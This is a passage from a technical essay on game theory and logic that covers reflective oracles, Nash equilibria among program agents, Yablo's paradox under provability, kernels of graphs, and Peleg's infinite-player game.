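In the last row, nothing is random. M never outputs 1, yet the oracle always answers that M outputs 1 with probability greater than 0. The definition permits this wrong answer because the probability exactly equals the threshold. If the oracle had to be right here too, M would output 1 exactly when it had no chance of outputting 1, and the paradox would return.

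The definition extends to programs that may never halt. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) uses a version in which each machine has a number q, and the oracle answers yes for thresholds below q and no for thresholds above it. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever. Then q can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5, so the oracle in effect divides the 0.2 probability of running forever between the two outputs. Any program with access to the oracle can find q to any desired precision by trying one threshold after another.

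### Why such an oracle exists

Fallenstein and colleagues describe an oracle by an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1. The list has an entry for each question (M, p), giving the probability of a yes, and an entry v(M) for each machine, giving the probability that it outputs 1. A machine that is partway through a run counts as a machine of its own. Programs and rational numbers are countable, so the list is too. Any list can then be revised by these rules:

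- The entry for (M, p) becomes 1 if v(M) > p and 0 if v(M) < p. If v(M) = p, it can become any number from 0 to 1.
- If M's next step is to halt with output 0 or 1, v(M) becomes that output.
- If M's next step is an ordinary calculation that leads to M′, v(M) becomes v(M′).
- If M tosses a coin, v(M) becomes the average of the values for the two resulting machines, weighted by the coin's probabilities.
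- If M calls the oracle, v(M) becomes the same kind of average, weighted by the listed probability of a yes.

A list that is a possible revision of itself gives a reflective oracle. To prove this, Fallenstein and colleagues use induction on the number of steps to show that v(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 and at most the probability that it does not output 0. These two probabilities are equal if M always halts with output 0 or 1.

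Such a list exists by Ky Fan's 1952 extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to infinitely many dimensions. The set of all lists is convex and compact, as the theorem requires. Every list must also have at least one revision, and the revisions of a list must form a closed convex set. The rules must also have a closed graph, meaning that if a sequence of lists converges to L, and revisions of those lists converge to R, then R must be a revision of L.

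A closed graph is the equivalent of continuity for a rule that allows several results. If v(M) is greater than p in the limit L, it is greater than p in every list from some point on in the series, so the revised answers are eventually all 1, and so is their limit. The difficult case is v(M) = p, where the required answer jumps from 0 to 1 and a rule that demanded one particular answer would leave a gap in the graph. Allowing every probability there fills the gap, which is where the contrary program's fixed point lies.

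One fixed point covers all machines at once, so an infinite population of programs needs no further argument. PA doesn't have to prove anything about the population either. Some of the agents discussed earlier defect if their own number codes a contradiction in ZF. If ZF is consistent, an oracle can give the same answers about them as about agents without this check, because its answers depend on what programs do, not on what PA can prove about them.

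Fallenstein and colleagues also prove the stronger result that one can fix the answers to any set of questions in advance and still find an oracle that is reflective about all the others.

### How agents with an oracle reach a Nash equilibrium

Take an agent that chooses between actions 0 and 1, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It has a model of its surroundings, which may contain other agents of the same kind. Let u(a) be the average payoff in this model if the agent's own action is replaced by a. The agent writes a program E that outputs 1 with probability

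(u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2.

The probability that E outputs 1 exceeds ½ exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle about (E, ½), takes action 1 if the answer is yes, and otherwise takes action 0. If both actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, which doesn't lower the agent's expected utility. Each agent calls the oracle once and never runs the others, so they don't simulate one another endlessly.

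In matching pennies, let s₁ and s₂ be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. The first player wants the coins to match, and gets an average of s₂ from heads and 1 − s₂ from tails, so the first player's E outputs 1 with probability s₂. The second player's E outputs 1 with probability 1 − s₁. If s₂ were above ½, the first player would always choose heads and the second would always choose tails, so s₂ would be 0, a contradiction. A value below ½ leads to a similar contradiction. Both players therefore choose heads with probability ½, and their randomness comes from the oracle's answers.

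Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, for any finite number of players, the agents' action probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers their questions reflectively. Every Nash equilibrium of the game also comes from some reflective oracle. Because each agent's choice depends only on the answer to its own question, the same reasoning shows that every agent in an infinite population makes a best reply, provided that each payoff program halts with probability 1. The result excludes payoffs that depend on a tail condition, because a program that halts can read only finitely many actions.

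Conversely, Nash equilibria can provide some of an oracle's answers. For a finite set of n questions about machines that call the oracle at most B times each, and only with questions from that set, Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game with n(2B + 1) players whose Nash equilibria give suitable answers. The game for the contrary program has three players. One player's probability serves as the oracle's answer, another has to match it, and the third plays a variant of matching pennies that enforces the match. Algorithms for finding Nash equilibria can therefore calculate this part of an oracle.

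These agents defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the earlier payoffs divided by 3, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1/3 whatever the other player does, so E outputs 1 with probability 1/3 and the oracle always answers no. The agents compare actions while holding the other player's behaviour fixed, which is the kind of check that rejects two CliqueBots. An agent with access to an oracle does not have to decide this way. *Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) considers two players who each cooperate with the same probability as the other. Any shared probability from 0 to 1 is then consistent, including 1, where both players always cooperate.

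*Reflective oracles and superationality* proposes an agent that looks for a small change in the two players' behaviour that would benefit both. If there is one, the agent makes its part of the change with a small probability, and otherwise it acts as the oracle predicted. If the oracle predicts behaviour that such a change would improve, the agent departs from the prediction and makes it false. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only outcomes in which neither player could gain much without the other losing. The agent would cooperate even with DefectBot, so a second version defects whenever it expects less than the payoff it can guarantee itself. Two copies of the second version still reach a nearly efficient outcome, and neither does noticeably worse than under mutual defection.

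### The endless line with an oracle

Let each agent n on the endless line ask whether agent n+1 cooperates with probability greater than ½, and cooperate if the answer is yes. If rₙ is the probability that agent n cooperates, then:

- rₙ = 1 if rₙ₊₁ > ½;
- rₙ = 0 if rₙ₊₁ < ½;
- rₙ can be anything if rₙ₊₁ = ½.

All the agents can cooperate with certainty, all can defect with certainty, or all can cooperate with probability ½. Alternatively, every agent after agent 5 can cooperate with probability ½ while agent 5 cooperates with any probability. If agent 5's probability is 0.7, agents 0 to 4 all cooperate with certainty, and if it is 0.3, they all defect with certainty. The agents on the line ask only about one another, so the stronger existence theorem guarantees that each of these patterns belongs to some complete reflective oracle.

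The existence theorem guarantees at least one consistent pattern, but that pattern is no longer unique. With proof search, Löb's theorem left universal cooperation as the only solution because the agents cooperated if they found a proof and defected otherwise. An oracle query about a probability of ½ treats cooperation and defection alike, so it doesn't single out universal cooperation. Universal cooperation can also occur when no agent's own rule makes it cooperate regardless of the others, which allows an oracle version of the procrastination paradox.

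Each agent responds to its neighbour's probability, not its action, and the oracle answers each call independently. So if every agent has probability ½, the agents do not copy one another, and ten neighbouring agents all act alike in only one run in 512 on average. Although the probabilities are consistent, the actions are usually not a stable outcome of the original line of copiers.

All three constant patterns can arise as limits of longer and longer finite lines. As before, everyone acts like the last agent if that agent is CooperateBot or DefectBot. If the last agent tosses a fair coin, every earlier agent can have probability ½ too. Any limit of consistent patterns is consistent because the oracle's conditions have a closed graph. *Cooperative Oracles* uses a similar compactness argument to show that infinitely many players have a consistent outcome if their rules meet Kakutani's conditions.

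Randomness also helps with the ring of three agents that each do the opposite of the next. Suppose each agent asks the oracle whether the next one cooperates with probability greater than ½, and does the opposite of the answer. If agent 1's probability were above ½, agent 3 would defect, agent 2 would cooperate, and agent 1 would defect, contradicting the assumption. The same argument rules out a probability below ½, so the only solution is for all three to cooperate with probability ½.

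### Calculating an oracle in the limit

Kakutani's theorem shows that an oracle exists but gives no method for finding one. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, proved that some reflective oracle is limit computable. This means that a program can produce a series of estimates that converges to each of the oracle's probabilities, although in general nobody can tell when an estimate is close. The program numbers all possible questions and then works in stages:

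1. At stage k, it guesses the probabilities for the first k questions, in multiples of 2⁻ᵏ.
2. It runs the machines in those questions for k steps each, using the guesses as answers, and checks whether the results contradict the guesses.
3. If they don't, it refines the guesses for stage k+1. If no refinement works, it goes back and tries a different guess.

Each stage has only finitely many guesses, and rounding the answers of a reflective oracle gives a series that passes every check. The program therefore returns to any given stage only finitely often, and its guesses settle into a series that converges to a reflective oracle.

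No reflective oracle is computable, and Leike and colleagues show that there is no general way to use one to decide whether programs halt. If there were, a program could use the method to calculate, to within 1/3, the probability of the limit-computable oracle's answer to a question about itself, and then do the opposite without any randomness. Because the program's output would be certain, the oracle's answer would have to be certain too, and the program would contradict it. A program that only receives random answers cannot do this, because a single answer does not reveal its probability.

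### Learning about the other players

The agents so far have known one another's programs. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players of an infinitely repeated game who must learn how the others play. They proved that play approaches a Nash equilibrium if each player acts optimally on beliefs that give positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use. The difficulty is finding a large class of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about the class itself.

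A small example is a class of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until some round t or until someone defects, whichever comes first, and defects from then on. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies its opponent is using, the player's best reply is also in the class. According to Leike and colleagues, adding TitForTat, which copies the opponent's last action, breaks this property.

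The class of all computable strategies fails because a predictor that does well against all of them is not itself computable. Kusum explains that adding a deterministic oracle does not help, because it strengthens the predictor but also makes the strategies harder to predict. With a reflective oracle, however, the class of all programs that use it contains a predictor that does almost as well as any member. If a rival predictor's shortest description is K bits long, this predictor gives every sequence of events at least 2⁻ᴷ times the probability the rival gives it. It can also learn partial patterns. If every second bit of a sequence repeats the one before, it learns to predict those bits even when no program could generate the others.

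*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses such classes to prove two convergence theorems that apply to any finite number of players with finitely many actions. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy.

| Game | How players choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A known, computable game that repeats forever, in which players see one another's actions | They maximise expected payoff | With probability 1, play eventually comes close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium |
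| Any computable game, which the players need not know and which need not repeat | Thompson sampling | The probability that a player's strategy is within ε of a best reply approaches 1 |

Under Thompson sampling, a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts on it for a while, and then picks again. The players need not know how many others there are, or even that others exist. Leike and colleagues had already proved the second theorem, but Wyeth and colleagues say that the earlier paper did not correctly formulate or prove the first.

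Players who only maximise expected payoff can fail in unknown games because they may never explore. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one player of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the other always plays heads. Each believes that deviating from this routine will probably leave it with no payoff from then on. The second player wins only a third of the rounds and could easily do better, but this belief keeps it from trying anything else.

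Earlier impossibility theorems suggested that no large class could work. One, by John Nachbar, assumes that for every random strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one whose moves the random strategy always makes with at least some minimum probability. Wyeth and colleagues give a strategy that violates this assumption. In round t, it queries the oracle about what program number t will do and does the opposite, so it is certain to differ from each deterministic program at some point.

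Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different problem, which arises when a small random amount is added to each payoff in matching pennies. The two actions then almost never have exactly equal value, so the players have no reason to randomise, and they cannot learn to predict each other without one of them exploiting the other. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their class is countable and does not allow payoffs to change by arbitrary real amounts. They add that the oracle can make the two actions exactly equal in value, because the way it fills in the probabilities of programs that do not halt affects the players' beliefs.

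### The oracle as a hidden coordinator

All these results assume that every agent uses the same oracle, and the choice of oracle can change the outcome. On the endless line, identical source code leads every agent to cooperate under one oracle and to defect under another. In a game with several Nash equilibria, the oracle also determines which one the players reach, although it is not itself a player.

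Agents with different oracles can fail to coordinate. Suppose each of two agents cooperates if, according to its oracle, the other cooperates with probability greater than ½. There is a reflective oracle with which both cooperate and another with which both defect. If the first agent uses the former and the second uses the latter, the first cooperates and the second defects, and both have predicted wrongly. Fallenstein and colleagues show that mutual prediction can be consistent, but they don't show how separate agents would come to share the same predictions.

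Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify. But they defend it for an agent that predicts both itself and its environment, since such an agent can sensibly use one oracle for both. Their convergence results should still hold if the environment uses no oracle, as long as the agent's hypothesis class contains that environment. The class contains every computable environment, whichever oracle the agent has. More speculatively, they suggest that members of a common culture, or the parts of a single mind, might share an oracle.

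The defence for a single agent does not apply to programs that different people wrote independently. These people could all adopt the search procedure of Leike and colleagues, but the oracle it finds can depend on how it orders the questions and its guesses, so they would also have to agree on those orderings. Even then, two agents that stopped the search at different stages could get different answers.

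## When no stable outcome exists

If three agents in a ring each do the opposite of the next, no outcome is stable. Proof search, delays and random answers each let such a ring behave consistently, but only by changing what the agents respond to. An infinite population can lack a stable outcome even if it contains no ring. The standard example comes from a paradox about truth that Stephen Yablo described in 1985 and published separately in 1993. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Yablo Paradox*, Saul Kripke had raised the possibility of such a paradox in 1975, and Albert Visser independently found a closely related one.

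### Yablo's paradox as a population

Let each agent cooperate if and only if all later agents defect:

pₙ ↔ (¬pₘ for every m > n).

Every arrow in the dependency graph points to a later agent, so there are no cycles. But no assignment of actions satisfies all the rules:

1. Suppose some agent n cooperates. Then all later agents defect, including agent n+1.
2. Everyone after agent n+1 also defects, so by its own rule agent n+1 cooperates. This is a contradiction, so no agent cooperates.
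3. If no agent cooperates, everyone after agent 0 defects, so by its own rule agent 0 cooperates. This is a contradiction too.

A finite line with the same rule has exactly one stable outcome. The last agent cooperates, because nobody comes after it, and all the others defect. Each added agent moves the only cooperator further along, and the endless line has no last agent to cooperate. Any finite number of the endless line's rules can still be satisfied together if one agent beyond all those they govern cooperates and everyone else defects.

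A theory that states the agents' rules only one at a time does not yield a contradiction. *Yablo's Paradox and ω-inconsistency* adds to PA a new predicate F, which we can read as "agent n cooperates", and a separate axiom for each agent's rule. Steps 1 and 2 work for any particular n, so the theory proves of each particular agent that it defects. From agent 0's rule it also proves that some agent cooperates. This makes the theory ω-inconsistent, but it is still consistent, because a finite proof cannot combine infinitely many separate theorems. PA has non-standard models, which contain extra numbers larger than every ordinary number, and in such a model an agent with one of the extra numbers can be the only cooperator. Godziszewski and Urbaniak (2022), in *Modal Quantifiers, Potential Infinity, and Yablo Sequences*, add that a contradiction does follow from either the uniform principles mentioned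 earlier or the ω-rule, which lets one conclude "for every n" from infinitely many separate proofs.

Philosophers disagree about whether the paradox is free of self-reference. Graham Priest argued in 1997 that it is not, because the formula that describes the whole list refers to itself. Agents written by quining with a parameter are self-referential in the same way. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Priest is right about the formula, but its self-reference may not explain the paradox, since every arithmetic formula with one variable is self-referential in this technical sense and most are harmless.

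### Replacing truth with provability

Now let the agents respond to what PA can prove about later agents. There are two natural ways to adapt Yablo's rule:

- Agent n cooperates unless PA proves of some later agent that it cooperates.
- Agent n cooperates if PA proves of every later agent that it defects.

If PA proved exactly the truths about the agents, both would amount to Yablo's original rule. But they lead to opposite outcomes.

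Cieśliński and Urbaniak (2013), in *Gödelizing the Yablo Sequence*, proved that under the first rule "agent n cooperates" is equivalent, for every n, to "PA is consistent". A uniformly described guarded family has only one solution, so we can check this result by confirming that "PA is consistent" is a solution. If every agent's sentence is "PA is consistent", the rule requires that sentence to be equivalent to "PA does not prove that PA is consistent". PA proves this equivalence, as in the earlier solution of p ↔ ¬□p. Since PA is consistent, all the agents cooperate.

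If every agent's sentence is "PA is inconsistent", the second rule requires that sentence to be equivalent to "PA proves that PA is consistent". This is the same equivalence with both sides negated. All the agents therefore defect, as a theorem of Leach-Krouse confirms.

| Agent n cooperates if and only if | "Agent n cooperates" is equivalent to | W₀ | W₁ and later | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
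| no later agent provably cooperates | PA is consistent | D | C | C |
| some later agent does not provably cooperate | PA is consistent | D | C | C |
| every later agent provably defects | PA is inconsistent | C | D | D |

The second row adapts another version of the paradox. Each agent cooperates if and only if at least one later agent defects. This also has no stable outcome, but Cieśliński and Urbaniak show that the provability version behaves like the first row's.

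Neither universal cooperation nor universal defection satisfies Yablo's original rule. Under the first provability rule, every agent cooperates even though all later agents cooperate too, because PA cannot prove that they do. Under the second, every agent defects even though all later agents defect too, because PA cannot prove that they do. As with the ring of three, proof search removes the paradox because the agents respond to what PA can prove rather than to what the others do. Every proof search fails in both populations, but a failed search leads to cooperation under the first rule and to defection under the second.

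Theories of truth show a similar split. In *Yablo sequences in truth theories*, Cieśliński considers two extensions of a theory based on Kripke's work. The extension that allows sentences to be neither true nor false proves every sentence in a Yablo list, while the one that allows sentences to be both refutes every sentence in it. The first result requires that the list can already be constructed in the base theory.

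### Searching for proofs in order

Barkley Rosser introduced a kind of provability that depends on the order of proofs. A sentence is Rosser-provable if it has a proof and no proof of its negation comes earlier in a fixed list of all proofs. An agent could use this idea by going through the list and acting on the first answer it finds.

If PA proves only truths, the agents above act as before. Under the first rule, if PA proved that agent n cooperates, it would also prove that agent n+1 does, because everyone after agent n+1 also comes after agent n. PA could check that no proof of the opposite comes earlier in the list and would conclude that agent n defects, which is a contradiction. So there are no such proofs, and everyone cooperates. Under the second rule, if agent n cooperated, PA would prove that agent n+1 defects. But agent n+1 would have the same reason to cooperate as agent n, so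 PA would have proved something false. Everyone therefore defects.

PA proves that a contradiction is not Rosser-provable. By Gödel's second theorem, it could not prove this if Rosser provability satisfied D1 to D3. Rosser provability therefore fails at least one of these conditions, so the usual proof that there is only one solution does not apply, and the agents' sentences need not be equivalent to the statement that PA is consistent. Theories that are consistent but make false claims about which searches succeed are even harder to predict. One of the FairBots described earlier uses such a theory, PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. In these theories, whether all the Rosser versions of Yablo's sentences are undecidable depends on how one represents proofs as numbers.

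### Agents that consult only finitely many others

Yablo's agents each consult infinitely many others. Bernardi (2009), in *A Topological Approach to Yablo’s Paradox*, proved that a line of agents always has a stable outcome if two conditions hold:

- Each agent's rule refers only to later agents.
- Each agent's rule depends on only finitely many of them.

Bernardi calls the second condition continuity. A sequence of assignments converges if each agent's action eventually stops changing, and its limit assigns each agent that final action. The rules turn any assignment into a new one by having every agent respond to it. They are continuous if, whenever a sequence of assignments converges, the agents' responses to those assignments converge to their response to the limit.

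Yablo's rules are not continuous. Suppose that only agent h cooperates. The agents before h respond by defecting, while agent h and everyone after it respond by cooperating. As h increases, both the assignments and the responses converge to universal defection. But the response to universal defection is universal cooperation.

The proof of Bernardi's theorem builds a stable outcome from finite pieces:

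1. For each number q, choose any actions for the agents after q. These determine the action of agent q, then that of agent q−1, and so on back to agent 0. The result, b_q, satisfies the rules of agents 0 to q.
2. Since there are only two actions, infinitely many of the assignments b_q agree about agent 0. Infinitely many of those also agree about agent 1, and so on. Let b be the assignment made up of the actions on which they agree.
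3. Agent n consults only finitely many others. So there is some q, at least as large as n, for which b_q agrees with b about agent n and everyone it consults. Because b_q satisfies agent n's rule, b does too.

Step 2 is a compactness argument. It does not require a uniform description of the rules, and it allows an agent to respond to extra cooperators by defecting. But the outcome can depend on the arbitrary choices in step 1. For example, on the endless line of copiers, those choices can lead to either of the two outcomes found earlier.

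The same compactness argument works for agents that don't form a line, as long as the dependency graph has no cycles and each agent consults finitely many others. Any finite group can then satisfy its rules whatever the agents outside it do, so the whole population has a stable outcome.

Bernardi also shows that a stable outcome still exists if finitely many agents on the line break the second condition. The theorem applies to the agents after the last exception, and their actions then determine those of the earlier agents one by one. A line of agents that each refer only to later ones can therefore lack a stable outcome only if infinitely many of them each depend on infinitely many others. Even then, a stable outcome may exist. For example, if each agent cooperates exactly when at least one later agent does, universal cooperation and universal defection are both stable.

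### Odd cycles and kernels

The ring of three contrarians satisfies the finiteness condition, since each agent consults only one other. The proof fails at step 1, because working backwards round the ring leads to an agent whose action is already fixed. Compactness can combine solutions for finite groups, but this group has none. A ring of four contrarians has two stable outcomes, in which cooperators and defectors alternate.

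Graph theorists have studied a general version of the contrarian rule, in which each agent cooperates if and only if everyone it consults defects. In a stable outcome, no cooperator consults another cooperator, and every defector consults at least one cooperator. Graph theorists call such a set of cooperators a kernel of the graph of who consults whom. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced the idea in their 1944 book on game theory. Yablo's population is the case in which everyone consults all later agents.

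Moses Richardson proved the main theorem about kernels in 1953. As stated by Walicki, in *Kernels of digraphs with finitely many ends*, a directed graph without odd cycles has a kernel if it meets either of these conditions:

- Each point has only finitely many outgoing arrows.
- There is no endless path of arrows through distinct points.

Yablo's graph has no cycles but meets neither condition.

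For rules other than the contrarian rule, the length of a cycle in the dependency graph does not determine whether a stable outcome exists. Suppose agent A copies agent B, and B does the opposite of A. They form a cycle of length two but have no stable outcome. Copying is the same as reversing twice, so to describe them with the contrarian rule alone, we need a third agent between A and B, which gives a cycle of length three. Walicki (2023), in *Reference graphs, dependence relations and kernel theory in analysis of paradoxes*, argues that translating every rule in this way makes the analysis more precise without limiting what it can describe.

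An odd cycle can also have a stable outcome if an agent outside it fixes the choice of one of its members. Suppose agent 1 in the ring of three also consults an agent that consults nobody. The outsider cooperates, because nobody it consults cooperates. Agent 1 therefore defects. Agent 3 consults agent 1, so it cooperates, and agent 2 consults agent 3, so it defects. These choices satisfy every agent's rule.

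Walicki extends Richardson's theorem to some graphs that have both endless paths and points with infinitely many arrows. Suppose agent n consults infinitely many assistants, each of whom consults only agent n+1. If agent n+1 cooperates, the assistants defect and agent n cooperates. If agent n+1 defects, the assistants cooperate and agent n defects. Agent n therefore does whatever agent n+1 does, and there are two stable outcomes. Yablo's graph differs because each agent has infinitely many separate routes to the endless path it belongs to. Walicki conjectures that a graph without odd cycles has a kernel if no endless path contains infinitely many points with this property, and proves the conjecture for graphs whose endless paths lead off to infinity in only finitely many ways.

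Probably no simple test can determine whether an arbitrary graph has a kernel. For finite graphs, the problem is NP-complete, as is deciding whether a finite population has a stable outcome. For infinite graphs that a program can describe, Walicki reports that the kernel problem is Σ¹₁-complete, which makes it far harder than the halting problem.

### Rules that depend on a tail condition

In one of Bernardi's variants of the paradox, each agent cooperates if and only if finitely many later agents cooperate. This is a tail condition, so it holds for every agent or for none. If it holds for every agent, they all cooperate, so infinitely many later agents cooperate and the condition fails. If it holds for none, they all defect, so the number of later cooperators is zero, which is finite, and the condition holds. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no stable outcome exists.

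Proof search resolves this paradox as well. Let F be the sentence "only finitely many agents cooperate", and let each agent cooperate if and only if PA proves F. If PA proves F, all the agents cooperate and F is false. If PA does not prove F, they all defect and F is true. So F is equivalent to "PA does not prove F", which makes it a Gödel sentence. PA cannot prove it, so everyone defects. If each agent instead cooperates unless PA proves that infinitely many do, similar reasoning shows that everyone cooperates.

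### Peleg's game

The same condition can prevent a stable outcome when the agents choose freely instead of following fixed rules. In 1969, Bezalel Peleg described a game in which infinitely many players, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each choose 0 or 1. A player who chooses 0 always gets 0. A player who chooses 1 gets 1 if only finitely many players choose 1, and −1 otherwise.

Without randomisation there is clearly no Nash equilibrium. If finitely many players choose 1, everyone else would gain by joining them, and if infinitely many do, each of them would gain by switching to 0. In a finite game, random choices would always provide an equilibrium. Rachmilevitch (2013), in *Symmetry, equilibria, and approximate equilibria in games with countably many players*, explains why they do not help here. By Kolmogorov's zero-one law, if infinitely many players choose independently, any event that no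 finite number of them can affect has probability 0 or 1. "Only finitely many players choose 1" is such an event, which leaves two cases:

- If its probability is 1, every player's only best reply is to choose 1, and then infinitely many do.
- If its probability is 0, every player's only best reply is to choose 0, and then nobody chooses 1.

Both cases lead to a contradiction. Randomising helps in matching pennies because a player can face probabilities that make both actions equally good, but here the probabilities are always 0 or 1.

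Rachmilevitch adds that the game has no ε-equilibrium for small ε, but it does have one by the definition in the same paper. If each player chooses 1 with probability ε, infinitely many players choose 1 with probability 1. Each player could then gain only ε on average by always choosing 0. The game has no approximate equilibrium under a stricter standard, which forbids players from choosing, even rarely, an action whose expected payoff is more than ε below the best available. *A note on discontinuity and approximate equilibria in games* makes the claim only for these "perfect" ε-equilibria.

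A game of Mark Voorneveld's has no ordinary approximate equilibrium either. *Equilibria in Repeated Games with Countably Many Players and Tail-Measurable Payoffs* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues, 2021) describes it as one in which everyone wants to be in the minority. A player who chooses 1 wins 1 if the long-run share of players choosing 1 is at most half, and a player who chooses 0 wins 1 if the share is greater. Everyone else gets 0. By the zero-one law, the winning action is certain in advance. In an ε-equilibrium with ε below 1/2, every player must therefore choose it with probability at least 1 − ε. But then more than half of the players choose it, so it loses.

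Voorneveld (2007), in *The Possibility of Impossible Stairways and Greener Grass*, calls games of this type "greener-grass games". These games have a set of outcomes that players want to leave when they are in it and return to when they are outside it.

Repetition can restore an equilibrium. Suppose the players, now numbered from 0, repeat the minority game forever, and a player gets a payoff of 1 for winning all but finitely many rounds and 0 otherwise. Let player i choose 0 in the first i rounds and 1 in every later round. In any round only finitely many players choose 1, so 1 is the winning action, and player i wins every round after the first i. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues prove more generally that such repeated games have an ε-equilibrium for every positive ε if payoffs are bounded, satisfy a technical measurability condition and do not depend on any finite number of rounds.

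### One infinite player has to be enough to cause trouble

Rachmilevitch also gives a game in which only one player's payoff is discontinuous. Player 1 wants to choose 0 if everyone else chooses 1, and 1 otherwise. Each later player wants to choose 1 if all earlier players do, and 0 otherwise. A player's payoff is 1 for correctly choosing 1, 0 for correctly choosing 0, and −1 for wrongly choosing 1.

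Whether player 1 chooses 0 or 1, everyone follows, and player 1 should have chosen the other. Randomising does not help. Player 1 would randomise only if all the others chose 1 with exactly the right probability. But if a later player might choose 0, the next player prefers 0 outright, and player 1 then prefers 1.

An approximate equilibrium does exist. For ε = 0.1, the first seven players choose 1 with probability 0.9 and everyone else chooses 0. Bernardi's result that finitely many exceptions are harmless does not apply to this game, because the players' interests form a cycle in which player 1 responds to all the later players and they respond to player 1.

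### A program equilibrium in Peleg's game

Peleg's game has no Nash equilibrium in actions, but it can have a program equilibrium. In one example, all players submit the same program, which receives its player's number n as input. The program reads the texts of players 1 to n − 1 and chooses 1 if any of them differs from its own text, and 0 otherwise.

If nobody deviates, everyone chooses 0 and gets 0. If player i submits a different program, every later player's program detects this and chooses 1. Infinitely many players then choose 1, so player i gets −1 by choosing 1 or 0 by choosing 0, and cannot gain by deviating. Each program reads only finitely many texts and always halts, but infinitely many programs read each text, so they can punish any single deviator.

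### Why reflective oracles do not contradict this

Agents with a reflective oracle make best replies to one another even in an infinite population, but this result excludes payoffs that depend on a tail condition, so it does not apply to Peleg's game. Peleg proved that an equilibrium exists for any number of players if each has finitely many actions and all payoffs are continuous.

Yablo's rule illustrates what can happen when agents ask an oracle about programs that may never halt. Let Mₙ be a program that runs agents n+1, n+2 and so on in turn, and outputs 1 as soon as one of them cooperates. Agent n asks the oracle whether Mₙ outputs 1 with probability greater than ½, then defects if the answer is yes and cooperates if it is no. If the oracle always answers yes, every agent defects, so Mₙ never finds a cooperator and runs forever. A reflective oracle may give any answer about a program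 that runs forever, so these answers are consistent, even though every agent defects because of a later cooperator that does not exist.

Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2025), in *All Games Have Equilibria in Finitely Additive Strategies*, obtain equilibria by relaxing a rule of probability instead. Ordinary probability is countably additive, which means that for any infinite list of events, no two of which can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Khan and colleagues require this only for finite lists, and prove that every game with bounded payoffs then has an equilibrium, however many players and actions it has.

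Peleg's game has an equilibrium if probabilities only have to be finitely additive. It can be built from the outcomes in which the first q players choose 0 and everyone else chooses 1. As q grows, each player's action settles on 0, but infinitely many players choose 1 in every such outcome. In the limit, a finitely additive probability can assign probability 1 to each player choosing 0 and also to the event that infinitely many players choose 1. Nobody gains by switching to 1, so this is an equilibrium. Countable additivity would rule it out, because if each player chose 0 with probability 1, the probability that anyone chose 1 would be zero.

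Khan and colleagues defend such equilibria as limits of equilibria in finite approximations to a game and argue that anyone who rejects them must explain what is wrong with the approximations. For a population of actual programs, the answer is that if every program outputs 0, the infinitely many players who supposedly choose 1 do not exist.

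## When several stable outcomes exist, and what chooses among them

If two agents each cooperate if and only if the other does, there are two stable outcomes, one where both cooperate and one where both defect. A population of m separate pairs like this has 2ᵐ stable outcomes, and a population of infinitely many pairs has as many as there are real numbers. The agents' rules alone do not determine which outcome occurs. If the agents share a reflective oracle, the oracle's answers determine the outcome. Without one, the prediction depends on how we interpret the rules.

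| Interpretation | Prediction for one pair |
|---|---|
| Least fixed point: agents cooperate only if the rules force them to | both defect |
| Greatest fixed point: agents cooperate unless the rules forbid it | both cooperate |
| Consistency alone | either |

For a finite group, we can calculate the least fixed point by first assuming that everyone defects, then applying the agents' rules until nothing changes. Starting from universal cooperation gives the greatest fixed point. Both calculations require that extra cooperators never cause anyone to defect. Suppose instead that each of two agents cooperates if and only if the other defects. The stable outcomes are (C, D) and (D, C), but both calculations alternate forever between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. No method that treats the two agents alike can pick either stable outcome.

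### Consistency alone

Van der Hoek and colleagues require only consistency. Their programs are decision trees whose branches depend on what the players do in past, present or future rounds. If the branches depend only on earlier rounds, there is exactly one stable outcome, because we can work it out round by round. For example, two TitForTat programs that start by cooperating always cooperate.

The outcome can become ambiguous again when a program's action depends on future rounds. The program Grim-Trigger cooperates until its opponent has defected and defects from then on. Another, Unforgiving-Ever, defects in every round if its opponent defects in any round, even a later one. When they play each other for two or more rounds, two outcomes are consistent with both programs. Both may cooperate throughout, or Unforgiving-Ever may defect from the start and Grim-Trigger from the second round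 onwards. In the second outcome, Unforgiving-Ever's first defection causes the later defection that it is responding to.

Van der Hoek and colleagues also consider a more cautious rule for the one-shot game, "I cooperate if and only if, given that I cooperate, you do too". Mutual cooperation is the only stable outcome between two agents that follow this rule, although van der Hoek and colleagues say that mutual defection is stable too. If an agent defects, the condition "if I cooperate, you do too" is vacuously true, so the rule requires it to cooperate. Against DefectBot, however, there is no stable outcome, because the condition is true exactly when the agent defects.

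In their view, having several stable outcomes is no more of an objection than having several Nash equilibria. The comparison is imperfect, because players facing several equilibria can still choose what to do, whereas these programs have already been submitted. Something about how they run has to determine what they output.

### The action that needs a proof

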